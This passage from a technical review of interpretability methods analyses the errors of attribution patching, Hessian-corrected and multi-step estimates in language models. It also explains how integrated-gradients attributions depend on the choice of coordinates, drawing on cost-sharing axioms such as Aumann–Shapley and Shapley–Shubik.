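If N is close to linear, the last term is small and the gap is nearly all of the error in the estimate taken before f. But we can't tell from the gap alone whether N is close to linear, so we can't use it to decide which estimate is better.

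An example with the final softmax shows what can go wrong. Suppose the model chooses between two answers with logit difference d, and the metric is the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The estimate before the softmax takes the gradient with respect to d, and the estimate after it takes the gradient with respect to the probability.

| Change in d | Exact effect | Estimate before | Estimate after |
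| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to −2 | −2.12 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| −2 to 6 | 2.12 | 7.05 | 7.37 |
| −6 to −4 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 6.27 |

In the first row, the gap correctly indicates curvature, but both estimates are much too small. In the last row, the estimate with the gradient taken before the softmax is almost right and the one with it taken after is three times too large, so the rule of taking the gradient after the nonlinearity would fail here. The logarithm largely undoes the softmax when the probability is small, which makes the metric nearly linear in d.

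In the middle row, the estimates differ by less than 5% but are both more than three times too large. The slope of the probability rises until d reaches 0 and then falls. Its average between −2 and 6 happens to be close to its value at −2, so the linear approximation to the softmax gives nearly the right change in probability. The error comes from the linear approximation to the logarithm, which the comparison doesn't test.

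The two estimates can also agree because the patch stays within a linear region of the activation function. If a neuron's pre-activation moves from 1 to 2, ReLU is linear over that range and the estimates are identical. But if the metric is the square of the post-activation, the exact effect is 3 and both estimates are 2. If ∇N is zero at the starting point, both estimates are zero regardless of how f and N behave elsewhere. To detect these errors, a researcher needs gradients at other points between the two activations, or an exact patch.

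## Second-order and multi-step estimates, and how large the errors are in language models

Attribution patching leaves out the curvature of the metric. Adding the leading curvature term gives the second-order estimate

∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

which is exact if M is a quadratic function of the activation. This estimate also depends on the coordinates, but for small patches the dependence is much weaker.

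### How the Hessian changes with the coordinates

Differentiating M̃(b) = M(φ⁻¹(b)) twice gives the Hessian in the new coordinates:

H̃ = (J⁻¹)ᵀHJ⁻¹ + Σₖ (∂M/∂aₖ) Cₖ.

Here Cₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old coordinate aₖ with respect to the new coordinates. *Constrained Multi-Relational Hyper-Graphons with Maximum Entropy* (2024) reviews the same formula as a standard fact of calculus. Under an affine change of coordinates, every Cₖ is zero and the patch difference δ becomes Jδ, so J and J⁻¹ cancel and ½ δᵀHδ does not change.

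The sum is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, as *A Basic Mechanical and Geometric Framework for Quasi-Static Manipulation* (2023), a robotics paper, points out. Attribution patching gives zero at every site in the earlier case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the Hessian term is generally not zero there, so a second-order estimate can still rank the sites.

Kristiadi and colleagues describe a modified Hessian for network weights. It subtracts a term that depends on the gradient and on a chosen distance measure, so it transforms without the extra sum. This doesn't settle which coordinates to use for activations, because someone still has to choose the distance measure. Ordinary straight-line distance in the original coordinates reproduces the original Hessian.

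The second-order estimates of a patch in any two smooth coordinate systems differ only at third order, because each has only a third-order error. To leading order, a nonlinear change of coordinates shifts the first-order estimate by ½ ∇M · J⁻¹φ''[δ, δ], and the sum over Cₖ cancels this shift.

For M = xy and the patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3), whose exact effect is 5, the estimates are:

| Coordinates | First-order estimate | Hessian term | Second-order estimate |
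| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x, y | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| ln x, ln y | 1.79 | 1.61 | 3.40 |
| x², y² | 5.5 | −3.125 | 2.375 |

The Hessian term removes the error in the original coordinates, halves it in logarithms, and makes it about five times larger in squares. In squares, the slope of M along the straight line starts at 5.5, drops to 5.05 within the first fifth of the patch, and then hardly changes, ending at 4.92. The Hessian term extends the rate of decrease at the starting point over the whole patch, which would take the slope down to −0.75.

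For the patch one tenth as long, the exact effect is 0.32. The second-order estimates are 0.320, 0.316 and 0.318, while the first-order estimates range from 0.278 to 0.325. Halving this patch divides the errors of the second-order estimates by about eight, as expected for third-order errors.

### Many small steps

A researcher can also split the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient at the start of each one, instead of adding higher-order derivatives at the original activation. The sum of the steps' estimates approximates the total of integrated gradients, so it approaches the exact effect as K grows. This works in any smooth coordinates, as long as the straight line between the two activations in those coordinates stays within the values they can take.

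The coordinates determine how fast the sum converges. With gradients alone, the error is approximately the slope at the end of the line minus the slope at its start, all divided by 2K. The difference in slopes is 4 in the original coordinates, 8.96 in logarithms and −0.58 in squares. Adding the Hessian term to each step makes the error shrink as 1/K².

| Coordinates | Gradients only: 1, 5 and 10 steps | With Hessian terms: 1, 5 and 10 steps |
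| --- | --- | --- |
| x, y | 3, 4.60, 4.80 | 5, 5, 5 |
| ln x, ln y | 1.79, 4.16, 4.57 | 3.40, 4.90, 4.97 |
| x², y² | 5.5, 5.08, 5.03 | 2.38, 4.93, 4.99 |

Taking the gradient at the middle of each step also makes the error shrink as 1/K², without second derivatives. In logarithms, ten midpoint gradients give 4.993, while five steps with Hessian terms, which also require ten backward passes, give 4.902.

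### The Hessian correction and the reliability score

Zhang and Wang apply these estimates to language models. They prove that the error left after adding ½ δᵀHδ is at most L₃|δ|³/6, where H is the Hessian and L₃ bounds how fast it changes along the patch. They compute Hδ without forming H, by taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. Their multi-step version applies the second-order estimate at K points along the patch. Each of the K steps leaves an error of at most L₃(|δ|/K)³/6, so the total error is at most L₃|δ|³/(6K²).

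They also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the Hessian term by the size of the estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|.

A score of 0.1 predicts an error of about 10% of the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the estimate could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Affine changes preserve the score because they preserve both of its parts. Zhang and Wang don't discuss nonlinear coordinates, but the effect is easy to compute. For M = xy and a patch from (1, 1) to (1.3, 1.6):

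| Coordinates | Reliability score | Actual error divided by the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x, y | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ln x, ln y | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| x², y² | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.3, a researcher would flag this patch only in logarithms. The disagreement persists for smaller patches, because all three scores shrink in proportion to the patch and their ratio approaches 4 : 9 : 1. The score has to depend on the coordinates because the error it predicts does, so a researcher who changes coordinates must recompute it.

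Across 3,600 attention heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between the score and the actual relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects.

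### Errors on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct next word as the metric. Besides the name task and factual recall, they used the Greater-Than task, in which a model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects.

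| Model and task | Attribution patching | Hessian, 1 step | Hessian, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points | GIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% | 41.35% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 77.68% |
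| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run | 30.56% |

On the name task in Pythia-410M, a single Hessian correction more than doubles the error, much as it did for the squares. The patches are too large for one expansion to be accurate, but taking five steps brings the error below that of attribution patching.

However, the error doesn't always fall toward zero as the number of steps grows, as it should. On the same task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. For facts in Gemma-2-2B, both multi-step methods have an error of about 40.6%, although they approximate the integral differently. Curvature along the line can't explain an error that remains after integrating along it. The estimates and the exact measurements may not describe quite the same patch, or rounding may matter. Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the best achievable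 accuracy and don't explain why its error stays so far from zero. Without an explanation, these percentages can't be attributed entirely to the linear approximation.

GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, which fits its aim of estimating joint changes. In a separate test on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. This error appears to be a median over all heads, so GIM may improve typical heads while distorting the few with the largest effects.

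Errors in attribution patching can change a head's rank. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 detects repeated names, and its exact effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which is too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. One Hessian correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, although the actual error is 3.4 times the attribution patching estimate.

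Across all heads, the correction changes the ranking of the estimates less than their sizes. On the name task in GPT-2, the rank correlation with exact patching is 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. The ranking improves at the top of the list. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, attribution patching finds 70.1% of the true top five heads on average, and the five-step correction finds 83.2%.

### Errors by type of site

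Zhang and Wang also report the median relative error for several types of site, before and after one Hessian correction:

| Site | Model | Attribution patching | With Hessian term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | GPT-2 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Output of a neuron layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |
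| Neurons, pre-activation | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, post-activation | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, pre-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, post-activation | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The large errors on residual-stream vectors agree with Nanda's early impression that attribution patching works badly there. The estimates are much better for small pieces of the same stream. For single sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2, they had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects on the name task.

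The neuron rows show how much a change of coordinates matters. Patching a neuron's pre-activation has the same exact effect as patching its post-activation, but the first-order error is six to eight times larger for the pre-activation. The Hessian correction removes 56–67% of the pre-activation error across three models, and 2–7% of the post-activation error across two. Even the corrected pre-activation estimates therefore have errors two to three times larger than those of plain attribution patching on post-activations, which requires no second derivatives.

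Zhang and Wang attribute the small gain from the Hessian correction after the activation function to near-linearity. Near-linearity explains why the first-order error is small, but not why the correction removes so little of it. If the remaining computation is smooth and the patch is small, the Hessian term should account for most of that error. Rounding could explain the discrepancy, since patching a single neuron often changes the output very little.

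### Whether local curvature predicts the error

Zhang and Wang's main conclusion is that the error comes mostly from the network downstream of the site and that the activation function's own curvature doesn't predict it. This is true by construction for attention heads and residual-stream vectors, because there is no activation function at the site. For pre-activation neurons, their own results are evidence against the conclusion, and they tested it with an incomplete formula.

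They estimate the local part of the error as ½ f''(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z the pre-activation. With N for the computation after f, the chain rule gives

M''(z) = N'(f(z)) · f''(z) + N''(f(z)) · f'(z)².

The local part of the error is therefore ½ N'(f(z)) f''(z)δ². Their formula omits N', the downstream gradient, so it measures a change in the neuron's value, whereas the error is a change in the metric. A linear N passes on all of the curvature in f, multiplied by N', although they argue that linear operations downstream pass on little of it.

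Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation moves from 0 to 1 and the metric is 0.05 times its post-activation. N is then exactly linear, so all the error is local.

| Estimate | Value | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact effect | 0.042 | |
| Attribution patching | 0.025 | 41% |
| With ½ N'f''δ² added | 0.045 | 7% |
| With ½ f''δ² added | 0.424 | 908% |

Zhang and Wang found that correcting with f'' alone gave errors above 750% and concluded that local curvature is the wrong quantity. The example produces an error of the same order even though local curvature is the only source of error there. They also found almost no correlation between |f''| and the full second derivative (r = 0.04). The missing factor N' varies from neuron to neuron, so the two could be closely related despite the low correlation.

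They also report that the full curvature is 2 to 66 times the local curvature, which is hard to reconcile with the 750% figure. If f'' were smaller than the full second derivative at a typical neuron, adding ½ f''δ² would change the estimate by less than the original error, so an error of about 35% could at most double. The two figures may come from different components or different kinds of average.

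Another of their experiments isolates the local part. On 128 pre-activation neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, attribution patching had an error of 33.3% with the raw logit as the metric. Apart from GELU, only the final normalisation and a linear map lie between these neurons and the logits. A single neuron barely changes the length that the normalisation divides by, so nearly all of the error must come from GELU.

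In the same experiment, the error was 40.9% whether the output metric was the log-probability, the probability or the loss, with differences of at most 0.03%. Rescaling the metric can matter a lot when effects are large, but these neurons change the probability so little that the logarithm is nearly linear over that range.

### What the correction costs

Exact patching of one site takes one forward pass. A Hessian correction for one site takes one forward pass and two backward passes, so it is slower than exact patching, and it is also less accurate. It can save time only if many sites share the same passes, but sharing them changes what the correction estimates.

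In an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe computing Hδ once for all sites together and then using each site's component to correct its estimate. Take M = xy again, with x and y as separate sites, and patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3). Patching x alone has an effect of 1 and patching y alone has an effect of 2, and attribution patching gets both right. The joint product is Hδ = (2, 1), so the correction adds ½ · 1 · 2 = 1 to the first estimate and ½ · 2 · 1 = 1 to the second. The corrected estimates, 2 and 3, sum to the effect of patching both sites together, but each is 1 too high as an estimate of patching its own site alone.

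The interactions behind this problem are large in real models. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with Zhang and Wang's, divided the combined size of each head's interactions by the head's own curvature. In Qwen3-8B on the name task, the median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152 heads.

It is unclear whether Zhang and Wang used separate or shared products for their largest models. They count two backward passes per head, which would take 5 GPU-days judging by their estimate for integrated gradients, but they report run times of only 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

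Zhang and colleagues measured how long separate corrections take. In one setting a Hessian product took as long as 15 exact patches, although the exact patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. On a layer of Gemma-2-9B, correcting 256 neurons with five Hessian steps took 169 seconds on the name task, while patching all 14,336 neurons of the layer exactly took 125 seconds.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

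Zhang and colleagues therefore spend the compute on exact patches and use them to correct the sites they leave unmeasured. They call the method Guided-AP. For a single prompt it works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every neuron in a layer.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, chosen evenly from the whole range of estimates, and find the median error.
3. Add this median to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
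4. Use another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

Adding the same number to every estimate helps only if the errors tend to share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43–51% of cases, depending on the task.

| Gemma-2-9B neurons, total error as a share of total effect | Names | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
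| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% |
| 256 neurons corrected with one Hessian step | 1.32% | 1.76% | 1.03% |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% |

Attribution patching is already accurate here. These figures are sums of errors over a whole layer, so they aren't comparable with the median errors for individual neurons above. But they show that the large percentage errors don't occur for every model and measure.

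Rounding error may partly explain the shared sign. Every exact effect subtracts the same unpatched value of the metric, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the effects together, and a common correction would remove the shift. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the advantage over using the same time for extra exact patches fell from 17.4% to 10.1% for names in Gemma-2-9B. The advantage remained positive in every setting, so rounding in that step doesn't fully explain it.

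The choice of coordinates can also give the errors at different sites the same sign. If x and y are separate sites in the earlier example, attribution patching's estimates for both are exact in the original coordinates, too small in logarithmic coordinates and too large in squared coordinates. A correction learned in one coordinate system therefore doesn't carry over to another.

Zhang and colleagues found that much of the error remains after averaging estimates over many prompts, which researchers often do in the hope that errors cancel. They measured the errors for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks. When they split 50 prompts into halves, the heads' average errors in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.57 to 0.81. After averaging over prompts, the magnitude of the mean signed error across heads was 81–96% of the mean absolute error, so almost all the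 remaining error had the same sign.

Errors that recur can be learned from a few prompts and subtracted on later ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% for factual recall, but increased it by 52% for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues think the correction failed because they measured mostly heads with large estimates, and their errors on those prompts aren't typical of the same heads' errors on other prompts.

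### Measurements by other groups

The Hessian correction and Guided-AP come from overlapping teams, so measurements by others are a useful check on the size of the errors. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* made an early comparison of estimated and exact effects, for connections in a small attention-only model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531.

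Scatter alone is enough to produce the low slope, which the paper interprets as meaning that the estimates are about twice too large. In a least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the exact effects' spread to the estimates' spread. The correlation is √0.27 ≈ 0.52, close to the slope itself, so the exact effects must vary about as much as the estimates do. The evidence of overestimation is better for a few outlying connections. For these, moving gradually from the clean to the corrupted activation produced a curve that rose steeply at first and then flattened, so the slope at the clean activation exaggerated the total change. Despite the weak correlation, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits well.

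Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested whether normalisation, a suspected source of error, was responsible. They replaced the variable divisor in each normalisation of GPT-2 with a constant and fine-tuned the model, which became only slightly worse at predicting text. A simpler method that estimates each head's direct effect on the logits had an average error of 49% in the original GPT-2 Small and became exact after the change. Attribution patching on the residual stream did not become significantly more accurate, so most of its error there probably comes from attention and activation functions, although fine-tuning may also have changed how the model uses them.

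The accuracy of attribution patching can also differ sharply between similar models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects. In π0.5, most estimates were reasonably close in the early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. Changing the direction named in an instruction had a negative effect in π0.5 under exact patching, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested. None of these groups tested the Hessian correction, so the evidence for its gains comes only from Zhang, Wang and their co-author.

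## Integrated gradients: a fixed total divided differently in each coordinate system

For a single site, integrated gradients gives the same total in every smooth coordinate system, but each coordinate's share of that total can change from one system to another. A nonlinear rescaling of one neuron can change the share of every neuron at the site.

### Why the total is always exact

Let γ be any smooth path from a to a', so γ(0) = a and γ(1) = a'. By the chain rule, M changes along the path at the rate ∇M · γ', and, as for the straight line, integrating this rate gives the whole change:

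∫₀¹ ∇M(γ(t)) · γ'(t) dt = M(a') − M(a).

The right-hand side contains only the endpoints, so the total doesn't depend on the path. Along a given path, changing coordinates turns the velocity γ' into Jγ' and the gradient ∇M into (J⁻¹)ᵀ∇M. The Jacobians cancel at every t, so the integrand is also unchanged. A straight line in the new coordinates is usually a different path, but it joins the same two activations, so the total is the same.

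The integral requires partial derivatives at almost every point of the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example where this requirement fails. The function max(x, y) has no partial derivatives anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined for that path. ReLU networks have many such kinks, but the problem arises only if the path runs along a kink instead of just crossing it.

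### How the shares depend on the path

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, define a path attribution by splitting the integral into one part for each coordinate. Coordinate i receives

Sᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ'(t) dt.

They require the path to be monotone, meaning that each coordinate moves toward its new value without turning back. Integrated gradients is the path attribution for the straight line.

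For M = xy, the share of x is the integral of y with respect to x, which is the area under the path when x is on the horizontal axis. The table gives the shares for the patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3).

| Path | Share of x | Share of y | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change x first, then y | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Straight line in logarithms | 1.93 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Straight line in x and y | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Straight line in squares | 2.06 | 2.94 | 5 |
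| Change y first, then x | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Unlike the attribution patching estimate, the total is the same in all three coordinate systems, and the shares differ only slightly. But the two paths that change one coordinate at a time give the larger share to different coordinates.

The difference between two paths comes entirely from interaction. If one monotone path runs above another, the difference in the share of x is

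∬ ∂²M/∂x∂y dx dy,

taken over the region between them. For M = xy the mixed derivative is 1, so the difference is the area of that region. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, M is a function of x plus a function of y, and every path gives the same shares.

### Fixing the path or fixing the rule

Suppose a researcher keeps the same curve through activation space and only relabels the points on it. Under a componentwise change bᵢ = φᵢ(aᵢ), the slope with respect to coordinate i is divided by φᵢ' and its velocity is multiplied by φᵢ'. Every share is unchanged, however nonlinear the relabelling. (Under a block-diagonal change, the same cancellation preserves the sum of the shares in each block.)

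Integrated gradients therefore depends on the coordinates because it follows a straight line, and a line that is straight in one coordinate system can be curved in another. Multiplying each coordinate by a constant and adding a shift keeps lines straight, so it preserves the shares. Some nonlinear changes also keep a particular line straight. For example, if all neurons at a site move together from 0 to 1, applying the same activation function to each keeps their values equal, so the path stays straight. In a real patch, neurons start and end at different values, so applying the function usually bends the path.

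A linear change that mixes coordinates also leaves the line straight, but the shares then belong to new quantities. With u = x + y and v = x − y, the patch above gives 5.25 to u and −0.25 to v. One run of integrated gradients is enough to compute the shares in every linear coordinate system, because the average gradient along the line transforms in the same way as a single gradient. Here the average gradient is (2, 1.5) in x and y, which becomes (1.75, 0.25) in u and v. Multiplying each component by the matching component of the patch difference, (3, −1), gives the two new shares.

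Describing the same change with different quantities can greatly alter the attributions, as Sun and Sundararajan show with an advertising example. A company pays for adverts on search pages and on other websites. Both prices per click double, from $1 to $2 for search adverts and from $0.01 to $0.02 for the others. Clicks on search adverts stay at 100, while clicks on the others rise from 100 to 10,000. Spending rises from $101 to $400. With the four prices and click counts as coordinates, integrated gradients attributes $150.50 of the increase to prices. With total clicks and average price as coordinates, the price share is about −$2,397, because the average price fell. Sun and Sundararajan recommend calculating the shares for the detailed quantities first and then adding them up. For a group of neurons, this means adding the neurons' shares instead of attributing to the group's average activation.

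### Sprumont's example

The economist Yves Sprumont devised a small example in which changing the unit of one coordinate changes both shares. Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, reproduce it. Let t₁ and t₂ be the distances from two places, A and B, to a destination, and let the cost of travelling from both be

C = t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂.

The cost is 0 at (0, 0) and 3 at (1, 1). Along the straight line between them, t₁ = t₂ = t, so the shares are

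A: ∫₀¹ (1 + √t) dt = 5/3

B: ∫₀¹ (1 + t)/(2√t) dt = 4/3.

If we instead measure B by travel time, u = √t₂, the cost becomes t₁ + u + t₁u. This is symmetric in t₁ and u, and both still go from 0 to 1, so each share is now 3/2.

The exact effect of changing one coordinate alone doesn't depend on the unit. Starting from (0, 0), moving either coordinate to 1 raises the cost by 1. Starting from (1, 1), moving either one back to 0 lowers it by 2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each coordinate's effect over the possible orders of changing them. With two coordinates, each comes first once and last once, so each receives (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2.

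| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing one coordinate alone from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Changing one coordinate back from (1, 1), size of the fall | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, B in distance | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Integrated gradients, B in time | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley value, in either unit | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The two versions of integrated gradients differ only in how they divide the interaction t₁√t₂, which contributes 1 to the total. On the line in distance, √t₂ is larger than t₁ between the endpoints. For example, √t₂ is already 0.5 when t₁ is 0.25. Most of the increase in t₁ therefore happens while √t₂ is large, so A receives 2/3 of the interaction.

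In other units, A can receive any fraction between 0 and 1 of the interaction. If B's coordinate is w with u = wᵖ, A's fraction is 1/(p + 1). Distance corresponds to p = ½ and time to p = 1. With p = 2, A receives 4/3 and B receives 5/3, so B ranks above A, the reverse of their ranking when distance is used.

A's share always stays between 1 and 2, the two exact effects of changing A alone. Each coordinate's share is bounded in the same way on any monotone path if the slope of M in that coordinate only rises, or only falls, as the other coordinates move toward their new values. At each value of the coordinate, the slope then lies between its values with the other coordinates old and with them new, so two exact patches per coordinate would bound how much its share can depend on the units. However, it is hard to know whether the slope behaves this way in a real network.

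Wang and Zhu also discuss a rule that multiplies each change by the slope at the final point, which is attribution patching from (1, 1), and then rescales the results to add up to the total, as completeness requires. The rule gives 2 and 1 in distance but 3/2 and 3/2 in time, so enforcing the right total doesn't make the shares independent of units.

The same effect occurs with two ReLU neurons. Suppose the metric is the product of their post-activations, and a patch moves their pre-activations from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). The post-activations go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the total attribution is 1. Integrating along a straight line in the post-activations gives each neuron 0.5. Along a straight line in the pre-activations, the first neuron's post-activation stays at zero until halfway, when the second's has reached 0.5, so the first neuron receives 0.75 and the second 0.25.

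### Aumann–Shapley and Shapley–Shubik

Economists studied these rules before machine learning researchers adopted them. In a cost-sharing problem, a rule divides the total cost of producing a good among customers who each demand some quantity of it. Sun and Sundararajan treat attribution as a generalisation of this problem in which the starting point can be nonzero and the function can decrease as well as increase. Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley rule extended to this setting.

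The Shapley–Shubik rule instead extends the Shapley value. It switches the coordinates from their old values to their new ones one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each coordinate the average change in M that its switch causes. The rule evaluates M only at points where each coordinate has either its old value or its new one, so invertible componentwise changes of coordinates don't affect the result.

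The Aumann–Shapley and Shapley–Shubik rules are both scale invariant, meaning that multiplying a coordinate by a positive constant does not change the shares. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, proposed a stronger property, ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing changes of the measuring scales. His example shows that the Aumann–Shapley rule is not ordinal. He characterised the Shapley–Shubik rule by a set of axioms that includes ordinality. Ordinality alone does not determine the rule, because he also found ordinal rules of a different kind.

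Ordinality leads to on/off combinations because it forces each coordinate to finish changing before another starts. Suppose a monotone path passes through a point where two coordinates, x and y, both lie strictly between their old and new values. Rescaling x with its endpoints fixed can move this point to any other intermediate value of x at the same y. If the rescaled path has to be the original curve, that curve contains a whole horizontal segment through the point. By the same argument, rescaling y shows that it contains a whole vertical segment. A monotone path can't contain both, so at most one coordinate can be between its endpoints at any time.

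This argument covers rules that use a single path. *Simple random order methods to share costs* (2003) proves a similar result for rules that average over paths, provided they satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom. Additivity requires the shares for a sum of two cost functions to be the sums of the separate shares. The dummy axiom requires a coordinate that never affects the cost to have a share of zero. Among rules that satisfy both, the ordinal ones are exactly those that average over the orders in which the coordinates change, with weights that may depend on which demands are positive. The Shapley–Shubik rule gives every order the same weight.

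Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, derive averages over orders from a different set of axioms. Besides additivity and the dummy axiom, they assume scale invariance and demand monotonicity, which means that a customer never pays less after asking for more. The Aumann–Shapley rule violates demand monotonicity. For example, let M = xy/(x + y), with M = 0 at the origin, and start from (0, 0). If both coordinates go to 1, integrated gradients gives x a share of 0.25. If x goes to 3 instead, its share falls to 0.19, although M increases with x. The Shapley–Shubik share of x rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

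Computing the Shapley–Shubik rule exactly for n coordinates requires evaluating up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, which is impossible for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Sampling orders at random reduces the computation, but each order still takes hundreds of forward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same objection about computation for images and add that some combinations may be unlike any input in the training data.

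Another comparison of the two rules uses min(x, y), with a patch from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to x, because x is smaller than y along the path. Shapley–Shubik attributes half to each coordinate. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. But the integrated gradients answer depends on which coordinate represents y. If we use √y, y is smaller than x for the first third of the path, so x gets 2/3 of the increase and y gets 1/3.

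### Why no additive rule has both properties

The advantage of the Aumann–Shapley rule is proportional sharing. If the cost depends only on the sum of the quantities, the goods are interchangeable and everyone pays the same price per unit. Similarly, suppose two neurons in a network write to the residual stream in the same direction with equal weights, so M depends only on the sum of their activations. It is then natural to divide the effect in proportion to how much each neuron changed.

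For M = (x + y)³, a patch from (0, 0) to (1, 3) raises M by 64. Integrated gradients attributes 16 to x and 48 to y, in proportion to their changes. Shapley–Shubik attributes 19 to x and 45 to y. The 19 is the average of what x contributes if it changes first, which is 1, and if it changes last, which is 37.

No rule can satisfy additivity, the dummy axiom, ordinality and proportional sharing together. Wang and Zhu credit this result to Friedman and Moulin and to Sprumont. It follows from an older theorem that Aumann–Shapley is the only rule satisfying additivity, the dummy axiom, scale invariance and proportional sharing. Ordinality implies scale invariance, so a rule that satisfied the first four properties would have to be Aumann–Shapley, which isn't ordinal.

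Interchangeable goods may no longer look interchangeable after a nonlinear rescaling. If we replace y with its square root in the example, M is no longer a function of the sum of the coordinates. Proportional sharing in its usual form then doesn't apply, but ordinality still requires the same shares as before the rescaling.

### Giving up additivity

Sprumont proposed an ordinal rule with proportional sharing for two goods, and Wang and Zhu extended it to any number of goods. Their ordinal proportional method looks for scales in which every coordinate has slope 1 all along the line from zero through the new activation, then divides the total in proportion to the coordinates' new values on those scales.

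Returning to the original coordinates gives an equivalent description as a path attribution. The path x(s), with s running from 0 to 1, satisfies

∂M/∂aᵢ(x(s)) · xᵢ'(s) = qᵢ,

where each qᵢ is constant. Each coordinate thus contributes to M at a constant rate. It moves slowly where M is steep in that coordinate and quickly where M is nearly flat. The constants must make all coordinates arrive at their new values together, and qᵢ is then the share of coordinate i. A componentwise change multiplies the velocity and divides the slope by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the equation, and the shares are ordinal.

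For M = xy and the patch from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the path is y = x^1.585, because 2^1.585 = 3. This path is a straight line in logarithmic coordinates, and it gives shares of 1.93 to x and 3.07 to y. M depends only on the sum of the logarithmic coordinates, so the method uses proportional sharing there and keeps the same shares in all other units. In Sprumont's example, each share is 3/2, whether B's coordinate is distance or time.

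The method isn't additive because the path depends on M. This matters to researchers who use a logit difference, because without additivity, the shares for the difference aren't guaranteed to equal the shares for one logit minus those for the other.

The required path also doesn't always exist. Wang and Zhu prove that it exists and is unique under these conditions, which apply to all nonnegative values of the coordinates:

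- M is twice continuously differentiable, and every coordinate has a positive change.
- Every slope lies between two positive numbers, α and β.
- For each coordinate, the absolute values of its second derivatives, including the mixed ones, add up to at most d, where d < α²/(2Qβ) and Q is the largest change in any coordinate.

For example, if all slopes lie between 1 and 2 and the largest change is 1, d must be less than ¼. For two goods, Sprumont needed only the bounds on the slopes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. M = x² + y³ has slopes of zero at the origin, but using x² and y³ as coordinates gives slopes of 1 everywhere.

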